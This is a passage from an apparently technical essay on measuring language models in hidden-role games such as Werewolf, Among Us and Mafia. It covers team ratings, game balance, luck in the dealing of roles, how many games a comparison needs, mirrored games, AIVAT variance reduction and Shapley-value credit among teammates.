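Foaster and SocialGym both avoid dividing credit among teammates by having one model play the whole village. That model's rating is also the team's average, so the formula becomes the one for a two-player game. If the villagers lose because they refuse to believe their seer, the loss lowers the rating of the one model that played them all.

However, the rating describes a team of copies of one model. A model that works well with itself may not work well with other models, and the substitution effect defined earlier concerns one seat among other models. In one of Foaster's games, two GPT-OSS-120B werewolves defended themselves with almost the same speech, and a villager pointed out that they seemed to share a script. A GPT-OSS werewolf with a different model as its partner would not have given itself away like that.

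Copying teammates can also help a team win. In Insider, players ask questions to find a secret word, and one of them already knows it and must steer the others without getting caught. Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model in SocialGym overall, ranks first in this game. Its ordinary players ask such poor questions that the informed player usually has to name the word, which reveals who they are. One player then accuses the informed player, and the others repeat the accusation word for word. They caught the informed player in 76 per cent of the games in which somebody found the word. GPT-5-mini's players caught theirs in only 26 per cent of such games, because they found the word together and the correct guess did not reveal who already knew it. Qwen3-1.7B might be far less useful in a mixed team, where the others would not necessarily repeat its accusations.

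### The gap between two ratings includes the game's balance

Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of 1360 and 1163 don't on their own support the conclusion that it is better at detecting lies than at telling them.

Suppose that model i has skill v_i as a villager and w_i as a werewolf, and that the game itself gives the village an advantage of b points. When model i plays the village against model j's werewolves, the rating difference that determines the result is

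v_i − w_j + b

The results contain no information about b by itself, so the fit has to absorb it into the two sets of ratings. It can do this by adding b/2 to every villager rating and subtracting b/2 from every werewolf rating. The gap between model i's own ratings is then

V_i − W_i = (v_i − w_i) + b

More games would not separate the overall level of villager skill from b, because adding 100 points to every model's villager skill and subtracting 100 from b leaves every prediction unchanged. Villager and werewolf ratings therefore have no common scale, so they cannot show whether a model is a better villager than werewolf.

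The difference between two models' gaps is meaningful because b cancels, and so is the difference between one model's gap and the pool's average gap. In Foaster's tournament, the villager ratings average 1249 and the werewolf ratings 1151, a difference of 98 points. Subtracting this average gap reduces Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap from 197 to 99. GPT-5's two ratings are similar, but compared with the pool it leans towards the werewolf side by 130 points. With 30 games on each side, the chance error on such a gap is about 90 points, so both leanings are uncertain.

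Foaster's plain average avoids the problem because b/2 is added to one rating and subtracted from the other, so it cancels. With unequal weights, b would shift every model's score by the same amount and would not change the ranking.

He and colleagues compare the gaps between a model's ratings in different roles with a baseline in which every player moves at random. In Chameleon, one player, the Chameleon, does not know a secret word that the other four know, and has to blend in. Random play gives the Chameleon an advantage of 200 rating points. Every model rated higher as the Chameleon than as one of the others, by between 52 and 540 points. The smallest gap, Qwen3-1.7B's, was 148 points below the baseline, so this model was relatively stronger on the majority side than random play would predict. The models' average gap was 138 points above the baseline.

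The two sides in Resistance are almost even under random play, so adjusting for that baseline only reduces GPT-5-mini's rating gap in favour of the Resistance side from 220 points to 211. Measured relative to the pool average, the gap is 334 points, because the average model did better as a spy.

Subtracting the random gap is equivalent to measuring each rating from that of a random player on the same side, so it shows whether a model's lead over a random player is larger as a spy or as a member of the Resistance. This comparison is well defined, but random play is a poor guide to the balance between competent players. In Werewolf, for example, random villagers make no use of the seer's knowledge, which good villagers depend on. The balance also depends on how well the players can talk to one another. When He and colleagues replayed their Werewolf games without the discussion phase, the werewolves'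 share of wins rose from 56 to 73 per cent, even though the rules about killing and voting had not changed.

The choice of opponents matters too. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89 per cent of their games against the other nine models but only 37 per cent against GPT-5-mini's own villagers. The role is easier in a weak pool than against a village as capable as the werewolves. To check whether ratings depend on the opponents, He and colleagues refitted each model's rating against strong, middling and weak rivals, and it moved by only 8 points on average. But that check combines 18 games and both sides, so it could miss shifts in the role ratings.

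### One seat in a large team counts for less

Most tournaments with mixed teams, including Game Arena's, give each model a single seat. Averaging the members' ratings then creates a second difficulty.

If a model is d points better than the player it replaces on a team of n, the team's average rises by d/n. A werewolf in a team of two adds half of its advantage to the team's average, and a crewmate in a team of five adds a fifth. The table shows the effect of a 120-point advantage when the sides are otherwise even. The last column gives the number of games needed to reduce the standard error of the model's rating to 50 points, assuming that everyone else's rating is known.

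| Size of the model's team | Rise in the team's average | Chance of winning | Games for a standard error of 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or a whole team of copies | 120 | 67% | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | 59% | 190 |
| 4 | 30 | 54% | 770 |
| 5 | 24 | 53% | 1,210 |
| 6 | 20 | 53% | 1,740 |

If an analyst rates each model from its own wins and losses, as if every game were one-on-one, a model that is 120 points better in both roles appears to be 60 points better as one of two impostors and 24 points better as one of five crewmates. The majority side's ratings will therefore lie closer together than the minority side's, even if the models differ just as much in their skill as crewmates. A reader might mistake this effect, which comes only from team size, for evidence that models are all similar at detecting deception and very different at deceiving.

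Using the average in the formula corrects for this, but only after enough games. Suppose the new model starts with the same rating as the others, their ratings are already accurate, and K is 32. On average, its rating rises by 82 of the 120 points after 50 games as an impostor, but by only 44 after 50 games as a crewmate. A series with equal numbers of games in each role, like Foaster's, would therefore show a narrower spread of ratings on the majority side if its teams were mixed.

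Random dealing makes up for the slower rise, because a model plays two and a half games as a crewmate for every game as an impostor. It doesn't make up for the loss of precision, because the number of games needed for a given precision grows with the square of the team's size. With six villagers and two werewolves, a villager rating takes nine times as many games to be as precise as a werewolf rating, but a randomly dealt model plays villager only three times as often as werewolf. The villager rating's standard error is therefore about 1.7 times the werewolf rating's.

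None of this affects a team of copies, where the whole advantage counts on both sides. Ratings can look very different in Undercover, another of SocialGym's hidden-role games. Four players have one secret word, two have a similar one, and nobody knows which group they are in. The majority-side ratings range from 815 to 1521, but the minority-side ratings only from 781 to 995. He and colleagues attribute this to the strong models' skill in the majority, where they cast 90 to 98 per cent of their first-round votes against an opponent. In a mixed team, each of those models would have had one vote in six.

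## Luck in the draw of roles and the number of games needed

In a tournament that deals roles at random, a model can win more often than it deserves for three reasons. First, the game may favour one side, and this bias stays the same however many games the organisers run. Second, the model may have drawn the favoured side more often than its rivals did. This is role luck, and it fades as the number of games grows. Third, the result of a single game depends heavily on chance, including whom the werewolves kill on the first night, whom the seer checks, and which of many possible speeches a model produces.

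An advantage for one side does little harm to a ranking by itself. If every model plays werewolf in exactly a quarter of its games, a village advantage shifts all their win rates in the same direction. But if some models draw werewolf more often than others, the advantage distorts the ranking, and a larger advantage distorts it more.

### How lopsided the games are

In their self-play test of Werewolf, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had one model play all eight seats for 500 games under each of four sets of rules.

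| Rules | Order of speaking and voting | Tied vote | Doctor may protect itself | Doctor may protect the same player twice running | Village wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Random first player | Random tied player leaves | Yes | Yes | 73.4% |
| No self-protection | Random first player | Random tied player leaves | No | Yes | 72.4% |
| Fixed order | Fixed | Nobody leaves | No | Yes | 60.6% |
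| Balanced | Rotating | Nobody leaves | No | No | 56.7% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about four points either way. The designers attributed the village's advantage to a strategy they had seen in pilot games, in which the seer reveals itself at once and the doctor protects it every night, so the werewolves can never kill their most dangerous opponent. But they added the rule aimed at this strategy, a ban on protecting the same player two nights in a row, only in the last step. That step lowered the village's win rate by 3.9 points, a drop that chance could easily produce.

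The large drop of 11.8 points came one step earlier, when the researchers fixed the order of play and stopped tied votes from removing anyone. They changed both rules at once, so the study cannot separate their effects. The tie rule seems the likelier cause, because a tied vote now wastes the village's only chance that day to remove a werewolf, while the werewolves still kill at night.

Other versions of the game favor the werewolves instead. In *CaM-Wolf* (2026), a study of Werewolf agents, the werewolves won notably more often than the village whatever the underlying model or prompting method. Part of the reason seems to be that the balance depends on the players as well as the rules, since results in He and colleagues' self-play games varied widely with the model.

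Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, found the same with Among Us. They built a version inside Minecraft, where the models see the scene and move characters as well as talk, and added crewmates one at a time to find an even contest. With GPT-4.1-mini on both sides, two impostors won all five matches against four crewmates, four out of five against five crewmates, and two out of five against six crewmates, so the researchers settled on six.

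Five matches per ratio are far too few to show that a ratio is balanced. Two wins in five are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent, and chance alone would often produce a difference as large as the one between five crewmates and six. The direction of that difference is believable, since the impostors need one more kill for every crewmate added.

Their main experiments, all with two impostors and six crewmates, are better evidence. GPT-4.1-mini again played both sides, in 48 matches per setting. The impostors won 60 per cent of matches when the crewmates kept running beliefs about each player and decided one step at a time, but 25 per cent when the crewmates kept a plain record of recent events and planned further ahead. With the same rules and model, changing the software around the crewmates lowered the impostors' win rate by 35 percentage points.

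*MINDGAMES* estimates the tilt from tournament results instead. For each agent and role it computes

role advantage = win rate in that role − average of the agent's win rates over all roles

An agent that wins 90 per cent of its games as mafia and 40 per cent as doctor, detective and villager averages 52.5 per cent across the four roles. Its role advantage is +37.5 points as mafia and −12.5 points in each of the other roles. Subtracting the agent's average removes its general strength, so strong and weak agents can appear in the same chart.

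The organisers applied this to Secret Mafia and to Codenames, a word game between two pairs in which one partner gives one-word clues and the other guesses. In Codenames the role advantages scatter around zero. In Secret Mafia they are consistently positive for the mafia and mostly negative for the detective, the doctor and the villagers. These positive and negative results are not separate findings, because an agent's advantages add up to zero across its roles, so a positive advantage as mafia forces a negative one in at least one other role.

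Two features of the data make the size of the advantage uncertain. An agent with 50 games has played doctor about eight times, so its win rate in that role has a standard error of about 17 percentage points. The released records also omit players who died before they could act. Most of these are probably villagers killed on the first night, whose side had started badly, so the villagers' recorded win rate may be slightly too high.

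### The size of role luck

Suppose a model plays N games and has the same chance q of drawing the minority side in each. Its share of minority games will differ from q by about √(q(1 − q))/√N. Every excess game on the weaker side costs it the gap between its two win rates. Therefore

role luck = (gap between the win rates on the two sides) × √(q(1 − q)) / √N

This is a standard deviation, the typical size of the error in the model's raw win rate. If the model's win rates on the two sides add up to 100 per cent, the noise from chance within games is √(w(1 − w))/√N, where w is either rate.

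In Game Arena's Werewolf, q is one quarter. Over 50 games a model is a werewolf 12.5 times on average, and the actual number typically differs from that by about three. Under the balanced rules the village wins 56.7 per cent of games and the werewolves 43.3 per cent, a gap of 13.4 points. Three extra werewolf games lower the model's expected wins by about 0.4, or its win rate over the 50 games by 0.8 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for two more lopsided games, the second of which is hypothetical.

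| Game | Stronger side wins | Role luck over 50 games | Chance within games | Role luck's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, balanced rules | 56.7% | 0.8 points | 7.0 points | 1% |
| Werewolf, standard rules | 73.4% | 2.9 points | 6.2 points | 17% |
| Six players, minority of two | 85% | 4.7 points | 5.0 points | 46% |

Role luck and chance within games shrink at the same rate as N grows, so a longer tournament doesn't change their ratio. At Game Arena, where each model filled 31,472 seats on average, role luck under the balanced rules is about 0.03 points and chance within games about 0.3. When the two sides win nearly equally often, an analyst can ignore role luck however long the tournament is. Role luck deserves attention when the stronger side wins about three quarters of the time or more and the ranking is based on raw win rates.

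The hypothetical game in the last row is plausible. One MindGames team reported that its agent at first won 16 per cent of its games as a villager and 88 to 96 per cent as mafia. Over 50 games with random dealing, such an agent's role luck is about five points. After the team raised the agent's villager win rate to 60 per cent, role luck fell to about two points, with no change to the rules. Role luck depends on the gap between the model's own win rates in the two roles, which the balance of the game only partly determines.

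An ordinary 95 per cent interval around a raw win rate already accounts for luck in the draw of roles, because the draw varies at random from one set of games to the next. But an organiser can remove this source of noise with almost no effort, which isn't true of most others.

### How many games a comparison needs

The larger problem is chance within games. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether model A is a better werewolf than model B, and cares about a difference of five points in the win rate. The usual formula for the number of seats each model needs in that role is

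n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × w(1 − w) / d²

where w is the win rate and d the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real difference. With w = 0.5 and d = 0.05, n is about 1,600.

With random dealing in Game Arena's Werewolf, a model needs about 6,300 games to play 1,600 as a werewolf, about 12,500 to play that many as the seer, and about 3,100 to play that many as a plain villager. Five points is also a sizable difference in skill. By the averaging formula in the previous section, it corresponds to about 70 rating points for one of two werewolves and 210 for one of six players on the village side.

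Game Arena's tournament is large enough to detect win-rate differences between models of roughly two points as werewolf and three as seer, since each model filled about 7,900 werewolf seats and 3,900 seer seats. MindGames set a minimum of 50 games of Secret Mafia in its final stage, which gives an agent about 17 games as mafia. With 17 games each, two agents' win rates must differ by about 48 points for the difference to be reliably detected. Even the 96 games of MindGames' offline test leave a margin of error of about ten points either way on a win rate over all roles.

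In the final table of the Unlimited division, the winner, Revac_8, won 43 of its 52 games and the fourth-place agent won 39. That four-game lead is about one standard error of the difference. The number of mafia games an agent draws in 52 typically varies by three or four in either direction.

Studies with more games face the same limit. *MafiaScope* (2026), a tool for inspecting how agents reason in Mafia, tested whether privately asking the agents about their suspicions changed the course of play. In seven-player games, the mafia won 84 of 120 with the questions and 89 of 120 without. The difference is −4.2 percentage points, with an interval from −15.3 to +7.1, so the questions could have hurt the mafia badly or helped it somewhat. Ahn and colleagues gave each of twelve models 96 matches as impostors. The first and third models won 68 and 63 of them, a difference too small to justify ranking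 one above the other.

Too few games can also create patterns that look like strategy. A ranking has a cycle when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which a reader might attribute to clashing styles. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no cycles in their full set of Werewolf results. Random samples of 1,000 games from that set averaged about two cycles, while samples of the full size averaged 0.05, so the cycles in small samples were noise, at least in this pool.

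The Game Arena team scheduled a fixed number of games per pair and considers that wasteful. It plans a scheduler that would give more games to pairs whose order is still in doubt. That helps a ranking, but the savings would probably be smaller in Werewolf than in chess because most pairs in the middle of a Werewolf ranking are close.

### Seats in the same game are not separate experiments

The figure of 1,600 assumes that every seat is an independent trial, but one result decides the outcome for every seat in a game. Game Arena's 31,472 games contain about 252,000 seats but only 31,472 results. If one model fills all four plain villager seats in each game, 1,600 villager seats come from 400 games and count as 400 trials.

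Two models are also harder to compare when they play in the same games. Suppose the same eight models fill the eight seats in every game. When A is a werewolf, B is its partner in one game out of seven, and they win or lose together. When A is a villager, B is also a villager in five games out of seven, and their shared result gives no evidence of which is the better villager.

In the other two games out of seven, B is a werewolf. A village win may then reflect A's good play as a villager or B's poor play as a werewolf. More games of this kind would never separate the two explanations, because B is a werewolf whenever A is in the village and B is not. Organisers can separate them by leaving some models out of each game or by letting one model hold several seats. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues allow for a model holding both werewolf seats in their substitution analysis.

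### Balanced schedules and mirrored games

The simplest way to remove role luck is to fix the number of games each model plays on each side. Foaster and SocialGym did this, as did Ahn and colleagues, who had each of twelve models play 96 matches as an impostor and 96 as a crewmate. If roles have already been dealt at random, an organiser can do nearly as well afterwards by calculating each model's win rate in each role and averaging the rates with the same fixed weights for every model. An offset for each side in the rating formula serves the same purpose.

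The share of games saved equals role luck's share of the variance in the table above. It is about 1 per cent under Game Arena's balanced rules, 17 per cent under the standard rules, and almost half in the hypothetical six-player game. *MINDGAMES* recommends publishing results by role next to the overall score and keeping the roles in the proportions that the game sets.

In mirrored games, the organiser plays the same deal twice with the two models' sides swapped, so that both get whatever advantage the deal holds. Clocktower Radio's *Changelog* (2026) records two changes to the mirrored games on a leaderboard for language models playing the hidden-role game Blood on the Clocktower. Before these changes, swapping the sides did not guarantee the same deal. In April 2026 the site began giving the Drunk, a player who wrongly believes they hold some other role, the same false role in both games.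 Two days later it fixed the random seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices, so that both games start from the same setup.

The gain depends on how much the deal decides. Suppose a deal raises a model's chance of winning from p to p + d, and lowers it to p − d when the sides are swapped. Compared with two fresh deals, the mirrored pair reduces the variance by the fraction

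d² / (p(1 − p))

If the deal always decided the game, d would be 0.5 and each model would win exactly once per pair, leaving no noise. If the deal shifts an even game by ten percentage points, the reduction is only 4 per cent. *Seeding for Success* (2025), a study of chance in tabletop games, found similarly small reductions. The interval on the win rate over 1,000 games is about three points either way, and playing them as 500 mirrored pairs usually narrowed it by only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

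Mirroring probably adds little to Werewolf beyond what a balanced schedule provides. The deal sets only the roles and who speaks first, and most of the luck arises later, in the conversation. Fixing the program's seed does not fix what the models say. With eight different models at the table, a full mirror also requires eight games per deal for every model to sit once in every seat.

Poker is more suitable because luck in the cards affects the results so much. In Game Arena's poker tournament, the organisers shuffled the decks in advance and had each pair of models play every sequence of 100 hands twice, swapping seats and cards the second time, a format known as duplicate poker. Each pair played 20,000 hands, but the uncertainty intervals were still wide. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 47 ± 7 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). The intervals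 of the next two models, o3 and Grok 4, overlapped almost completely.

### Correcting each result for luck

Poker researchers use another method, adjusting the results instead of the schedule. They needed one because matches against people are slow. In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against professionals over seven days and lost by more than nine big blinds per 100 hands. Professionals consider that margin huge, but the result was only at the edge of statistical significance.

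Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, describe an estimator that takes out much of the luck without favouring anyone. It starts from a value function, a rough estimate of how much each situation in the game is worth to a player. For every random event with known probabilities, such as the deal of a card, it adds a correction to the final result:

correction = expected value before the event − value after the event that occurred

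The correction takes a little off a player's winnings for good cards and adds some back for bad ones. These corrections average zero over all the ways the cards could have fallen, so the estimate is unbiased for any value function, though a poor one removes less noise.

The draw of roles in Werewolf is an event of this kind. In the self-play study, a village seat is worth 0.567 and a werewolf seat 0.433, so before the deal a seat is worth 0.75 × 0.567 + 0.25 × 0.433 = 0.534. A model that draws werewolf therefore gets a correction of +0.101, and a model that draws the village gets one of −0.034. A werewolf win then counts 1.10 and a village win 0.97. Across many deals the corrections cancel, since a model draws the village three times as often as werewolf. The corrections remove the role luck in the table above even if the true balance in the tournament's pool is somewhat different.

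Unlike earlier methods, AIVAT also corrects for the players' own random choices. If the analyst knows a player's strategy (the probability of each action in each situation), the estimator can treat that player's actions as chance events, like the deal of the cards. It can also average over all the private cards the player might have held, since the opponents would have acted the same way. In heads-up no-limit poker, AIVAT let Burch and colleagues reach the same conclusions with less than a tenth as many hands.

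Analysts can abuse the freedom to choose any value function. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) fitted the value function to the same 10,000 published hands they were evaluating, played by the poker program Pluribus and its human opponents. They could make every player appear to win by more than two big blinds per hand, although one player's gain in poker is another's loss. Other fitted functions could produce overwhelming statistical evidence that a player was a winner, or that the same player was a loser. Analysts should therefore fix the value function before they see the results. For Werewolf, that means taking the values from a separate self-play study and not changing them.

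The main applications that Kim and Sandholm list are all in poker, and there seems to be no published use of AIVAT in a hidden-role game. The obstacle is that AIVAT requires known strategies. A language model's strategy in Werewolf includes every speech it might have given, but the organisers see only the one it gave. They could estimate the probabilities of its votes and night actions by putting the same question to the model many times, but with an estimated strategy the result is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. When only the chance events are known, AIVAT reduces to an older method, MIVAT, which corrects for the cards alone. MIVAT reduced the standard deviation by less than AIVAT did, by up to 23 per cent in heads-up no-limit poker and 18 per cent in a six-player game. Under Game Arena's rules, almost the only chance event outside the players' control is the deal of roles, so MIVAT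 would remove very little besides role luck.

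## Sharing credit among teammates with Shapley values

A balanced schedule removes the luck of who gets which role, but it doesn't show how much each member of a winning team contributed. TrueSkill gives equally uncertain teammates the same update, and Foaster and SocialGym fill each team with copies of one model, which avoids the need to divide credit. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, divides a team's result according to what each member added. It is the best-known formula from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can achieve together.

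### Adding players one at a time

Suppose models A, B and C hold three seats on the village side. When a fixed reference model holds all three seats instead, the village wins 40 per cent of its games. A coalition is any subset of the three models, including none or all of them. Its value, v, is how many percentage points the village's win rate rises above 40 per cent when the coalition's members take their seats and the reference model holds the remaining seats.

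| Coalition | Village wins | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0 |
| A | 50% | 10 |
| B | 45% | 5 |
| C | 40% | 0 |
| A and B | 65% | 25 |
| A and C | 50% | 10 |
| B and C | 45% | 5 |
| A, B and C | 65% | 25 |

Together A and B gain 25 points, 10 more than the sum of what each gains alone. To divide the 25 points, we can add the models to the team one at a time and credit each with the resulting increase. That credit depends on which models are already on the team, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order.

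| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 15 | 10 | 0 |

For a team of n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φ(i) = sum over coalitions S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S plus i) − v(S) ]

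where |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is what i adds to them.

*Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (Yan, Kroer and Peysakhovich, 2020) gives the usual justification for Shapley values, that no other division satisfies four conditions at once. The shares add up to the team's total gain. Two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share. A player who never adds anything gets zero. When two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games. This last condition, linearity, is convenient in Werewolf because each village player's credit against a mixture of werewolf teams is the average of their credits against each team.

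A rule called leave-one-out takes less computation. It gives each player the drop in the team's value when that player alone is missing. It would give A 20 points, B 15 and C none, for a total of 35 when the team gained only 25, because it counts the ten joint points twice. It can also give too little credit. If either of two players could supply the same ten points alone, removing one doesn't change the team's value, so both get zero, whereas the Shapley value gives them five each. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) uses this property of the Shapley value in training a single model on many sampled answers to one question, so that correct answers that follow the same line of reasoning share the credit equally.

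### An empty seat

The example used a reference model because leaving a seat in Werewolf empty changes the game. The village of random voters described earlier won 23 per cent of its games. With one fewer villager, and so seven players at the start, the same calculation gives the village one win in 12, or 8 per cent. Compared with an empty seat, a villager who only votes at random would get credit for nearly 15 percentage points, just for keeping the werewolves from reaching equal numbers a day sooner.

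"Absent" therefore has to mean "replaced by a reference model", and the credits depend on which model is used. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) warn that in cooperative teams of language models, a very weak stand-in makes specialists look disproportionately valuable, while a very strong one can hide real contributions. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, but the example above shows both the mild and the serious form of the problem.

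In the mild form, the new reference model is five points worse than the old one in every seat. The baseline win rate falls from 40 to 25 per cent, and each model's credit rises by five points, to 20 for A, 15 for B and 5 for C. The differences in credit between the models haven't changed, but C now looks useful.

The problem becomes serious when the reference model interacts with the players. Suppose B is the seer, and the ten joint points come from A acting on B's warnings, which the first reference model ignores. A second reference model is no better than the first except that it heeds B's warnings. The baseline remains 40 per cent, but B alone is now worth 15 points instead of 5, and so are B and C together. The Shapley values become 10 for A, 15 for B and 0 for C. A and B have swapped values, although neither they nor the full team's win rate has changed.

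Yang and colleagues suggest a minimal stand-in for each role, such as a database agent that always returns an empty table, or a weaker model of the same kind as the missing one. The minimal stand-in is a poor choice for hidden-role games because a villager who says nothing is likely to look suspicious and draw votes, which is not the same as contributing nothing. A model of ordinary strength from the same pool would be better, and it would make sense to report the credits under two or three such stand-ins.

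### The number of games it takes

Exact Shapley values require the value of every coalition, and a team of n players has 2^n coalitions, which is 4 for the two werewolves, 64 for the village and about a million for a team of 20. Analysts usually sample instead. They draw a random order, start from a team of reference models, replace them with the real players one at a time in that order, and record the change in the team's value after each replacement. A player's average change over many orders is an unbiased estimate of that player's Shapley value. Yang and colleagues say that a few hundred orders are enough for a stable ranking.

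Sampling 300 orders is too few for Werewolf, where a coalition's value is its win rate and each game gives only a win or a loss. With one game per line-up and win rates near 50 per cent, the standard error on each player's credit is about four percentage points. Reducing it to one point requires about 5,000 orders, or 35,000 games for a village of six, since each order involves seven line-ups.

For a six-player team, playing all 64 line-ups takes fewer games than sampling orders to reach the same precision. About 360 games per line-up, or roughly 23,000 in total, are enough because every player's credit draws on all 64 results. Leave-one-out needs only seven line-ups but takes about 30,000 games for the same precision, because each credit depends on a single comparison. Sampling becomes worthwhile for much larger teams. With 20 players, sampling 5,000 orders takes about 105,000 games, while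 playing every coalition once would take about a million.

The 23,000 games would be nearly three quarters as many as in the whole Game Arena tournament, and they would give the credits for only one village, playing against one mix of werewolves and measured against one reference model.

### What random seating already measures

An ordinary tournament produces most of this information anyway. Suppose an organiser tosses a coin for each of the three seats in the example to decide whether the named model or the reference model takes it. When A plays, the four line-ups win 50, 65, 50 and 65 per cent of their games, an average of 57.5. When the reference model has A's seat, they win 40, 45, 40 and 45 per cent, an average of 42.5. The difference of 15 points is A's Shapley value. The same calculation gives 10 for B and 0 for C. This difference in averages always equals the Shapley value when players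 interact only in pairs, but the two can differ when an effect depends on three or more players together.

A tournament with many models doesn't even need the reference. If X's credit in a seat is its win rate minus the reference model's, and Y's credit is defined in the same way, then the reference model's win rate cancels when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is

win rate of X in the role − win rate of Y in the role

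Random seating gives X and Y the same mix of teammates and opponents on average, so this difference estimates the substitution effect of X over Y. An analyst can calculate it from a table of results by role.

The argument holds only if the model in one seat doesn't affect the mix of models in the other seats. This isn't true of the schedule discussed earlier, where the same eight models play every game. Suppose X is six points better than Y as a werewolf and two points better on the village side, and that these effects add up. The werewolf win rates of X and Y will then differ by 6.9 points instead of 6, because X usually faces Y, the weaker villager, while Y usually faces X. Drawing the model for each seat independently from the pool avoids the problem.

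Coalition values can also show the ten points that A and B earn only together. Shapley values don't show those points directly, since A's value of 15 could have come entirely from A's own play. Measuring teamwork therefore requires estimating the interaction between players.

### Interactions between teammates

Yan and colleagues estimate interactions by writing a team's value as a sum of terms, one for each player and one for each pair, with further terms for larger groups if needed. In the example, the individual terms are 10 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C, and the only nonzero pair term is 10, for A and B. Each player's Shapley value is then its individual term plus half of each pair term it belongs to, so it can be calculated without going through every coalition.

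They tested this on simulated agents that had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. They trained 12 teams of three, then scored all 7,140 trios that the 36 agents could form. With individual terms only, the model predicted the scores of unseen trios with a mean squared error of 0.79. Adding pair terms reduced the error to 0.07. The largest positive pair terms were between agents that had trained together. When used to pick two new partners for an agent, the model with pair terms found teams that scored above about 95 per cent of the best possible, while the model without them failed to build good teams.

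The result was very different in professional basketball, where modelling pairs of teammates barely improved predictions. Yan and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 7,380 games from six NBA seasons, treating each team's strength as the sum of terms for its five starting players. Adding pair terms reduced the average log loss, a measure of prediction error on which a coin toss scores 0.693, only from 0.631 to 0.627. To a first approximation, an NBA team's strength is therefore the sum of its players' strengths. That may be partly because coaches choose line-ups that work, so the data contain few badly matched teams, whereas random seating in Werewolf would produce many.

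Yan and colleagues prove that data from teams of a single size cannot always determine the individual and pair terms in a model. In a game with two werewolves, for example, adding five points to model A's individual term and subtracting five from every pair term that includes A leaves every pair's total unchanged, but it raises A's Shapley value by 2.5 points and lowers its partner's by 2.5. Results from werewolf pairs alone therefore can't distinguish a strong werewolf from one that is a good partner for everybody.

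For basketball, the researchers chose among the equally good solutions by penalizing large terms. A tournament analyst could instead require each model's pair terms to average zero over its partners, which makes the average member of the pool the reference. The pair terms then show only whether two particular models do better or worse together than their general records predict.

Detecting such an interaction takes a lot of data. If seats are drawn independently from eight models, any two different models play the werewolves together in about 980 of 31,472 games. The standard error of their win rate is then about 1.6 points, so only an interaction of three points or more would be detectable. A particular seer model plays with a particular doctor model in only about 490 games.

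### The Substitution Index

There seems to be no full Shapley analysis of Werewolf or Avalon. The nearest thing is the Substitution Index that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compute from the Game Arena tournament. They split each game's players into four coalitions, the werewolves, the plain villagers, the seer and the doctor. The value V(C) of a coalition is the share of games it won. The index for models a and b is then

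S(a, b) = average over coalitions C containing a of [ V(C) − V(C with b in place of a) ]

Every model serves as the reference for every other, so the result is a table of pairs for each role.

The published formula and its explanation contradict each other. According to the text, a positive value means that replacing a with b helps the team. Suppose a werewolf pair wins 40 per cent of its games with a and 48 per cent with b in a's place. The replacement helps, but the formula gives 40 − 48 = −8. Under the printed formula, a positive value means that a is the better teammate.

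Probably the text describes the results correctly and the formula has its two terms in the wrong order. The researchers report that adding Gemini 3 Pro Preview always improves the team and that GPT-5 mini is generally a weak teammate, which agrees with the Elo ratings. With the opposite sign, the weakest model in the tournament would be the best teammate. Anyone who recomputes the index from the released games should check the sign against a pair of models whose order is clear.

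Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 also improve a team in every role, unless they replace Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning are generally weak teammates, like GPT-5 mini. Results for the two Claude models are mixed and seem to depend on the role. This order is close to the Elo table's, so the index mostly confirms that ranking and adds detail about the models in the middle.

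Each game has only one seer and one doctor, so a coalition in either role has one member, and the Shapley index reduces to the difference between two models' win rates in that role. For werewolves and villagers, the index compares teams that differ in a single seat, but it then averages over all the partners, which removes the interactions that could show which models work well together. It also gives each coalition equal weight, however few games that coalition played, which makes it noisier than the plain difference in win rates.

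Another drawback of splitting the village into three coalitions is that any interaction between the seer and the villagers it has to convince occurs between coalitions. To study that interaction, an analyst would have to compare the same seer model across games with different villagers.

### Pairs of models

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also tried to rank the 28 possible pairs of their eight models directly. One pair beats another when both of its members are on the winning side and both members of the other pair are on the losing side, whatever their roles. They fed these results into Elo and three voting methods, but found the pairs too close to support a ranking. The pairs' Elo ratings ran from 0 to 231, with many only a few points apart, and one voting method tied three pairs for first.

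They suggest missing data as a possible cause, because 368 of the 756 entries in the table of results between pairs were empty. But 336 of those entries could never have been filled, because a pair can't play against another pair that shares one of its members, and each pair shares a member with 12 of the other 27. Only 32 of the remaining 420 entries were actually missing, so playing more games of the same kind would fill very few of the gaps.

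A likelier explanation is that the pairs really are close and there is little teamwork for the method to find. If a pair's strength were just the sum of its members' ratings, the strongest pair would be the two Gemini models, at 151 + 124 = 275, and the weakest would be GPT-5 mini with Grok 4, at 0 + 39 = 39. That gap of 236 is almost the same as the observed gap of 231. This check is rough because it covers only the two ends of the table, but it suggests that these models, in this game, combine more like basketball players than like the simulated agents that had trained together.

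### Credit among cooperating agents

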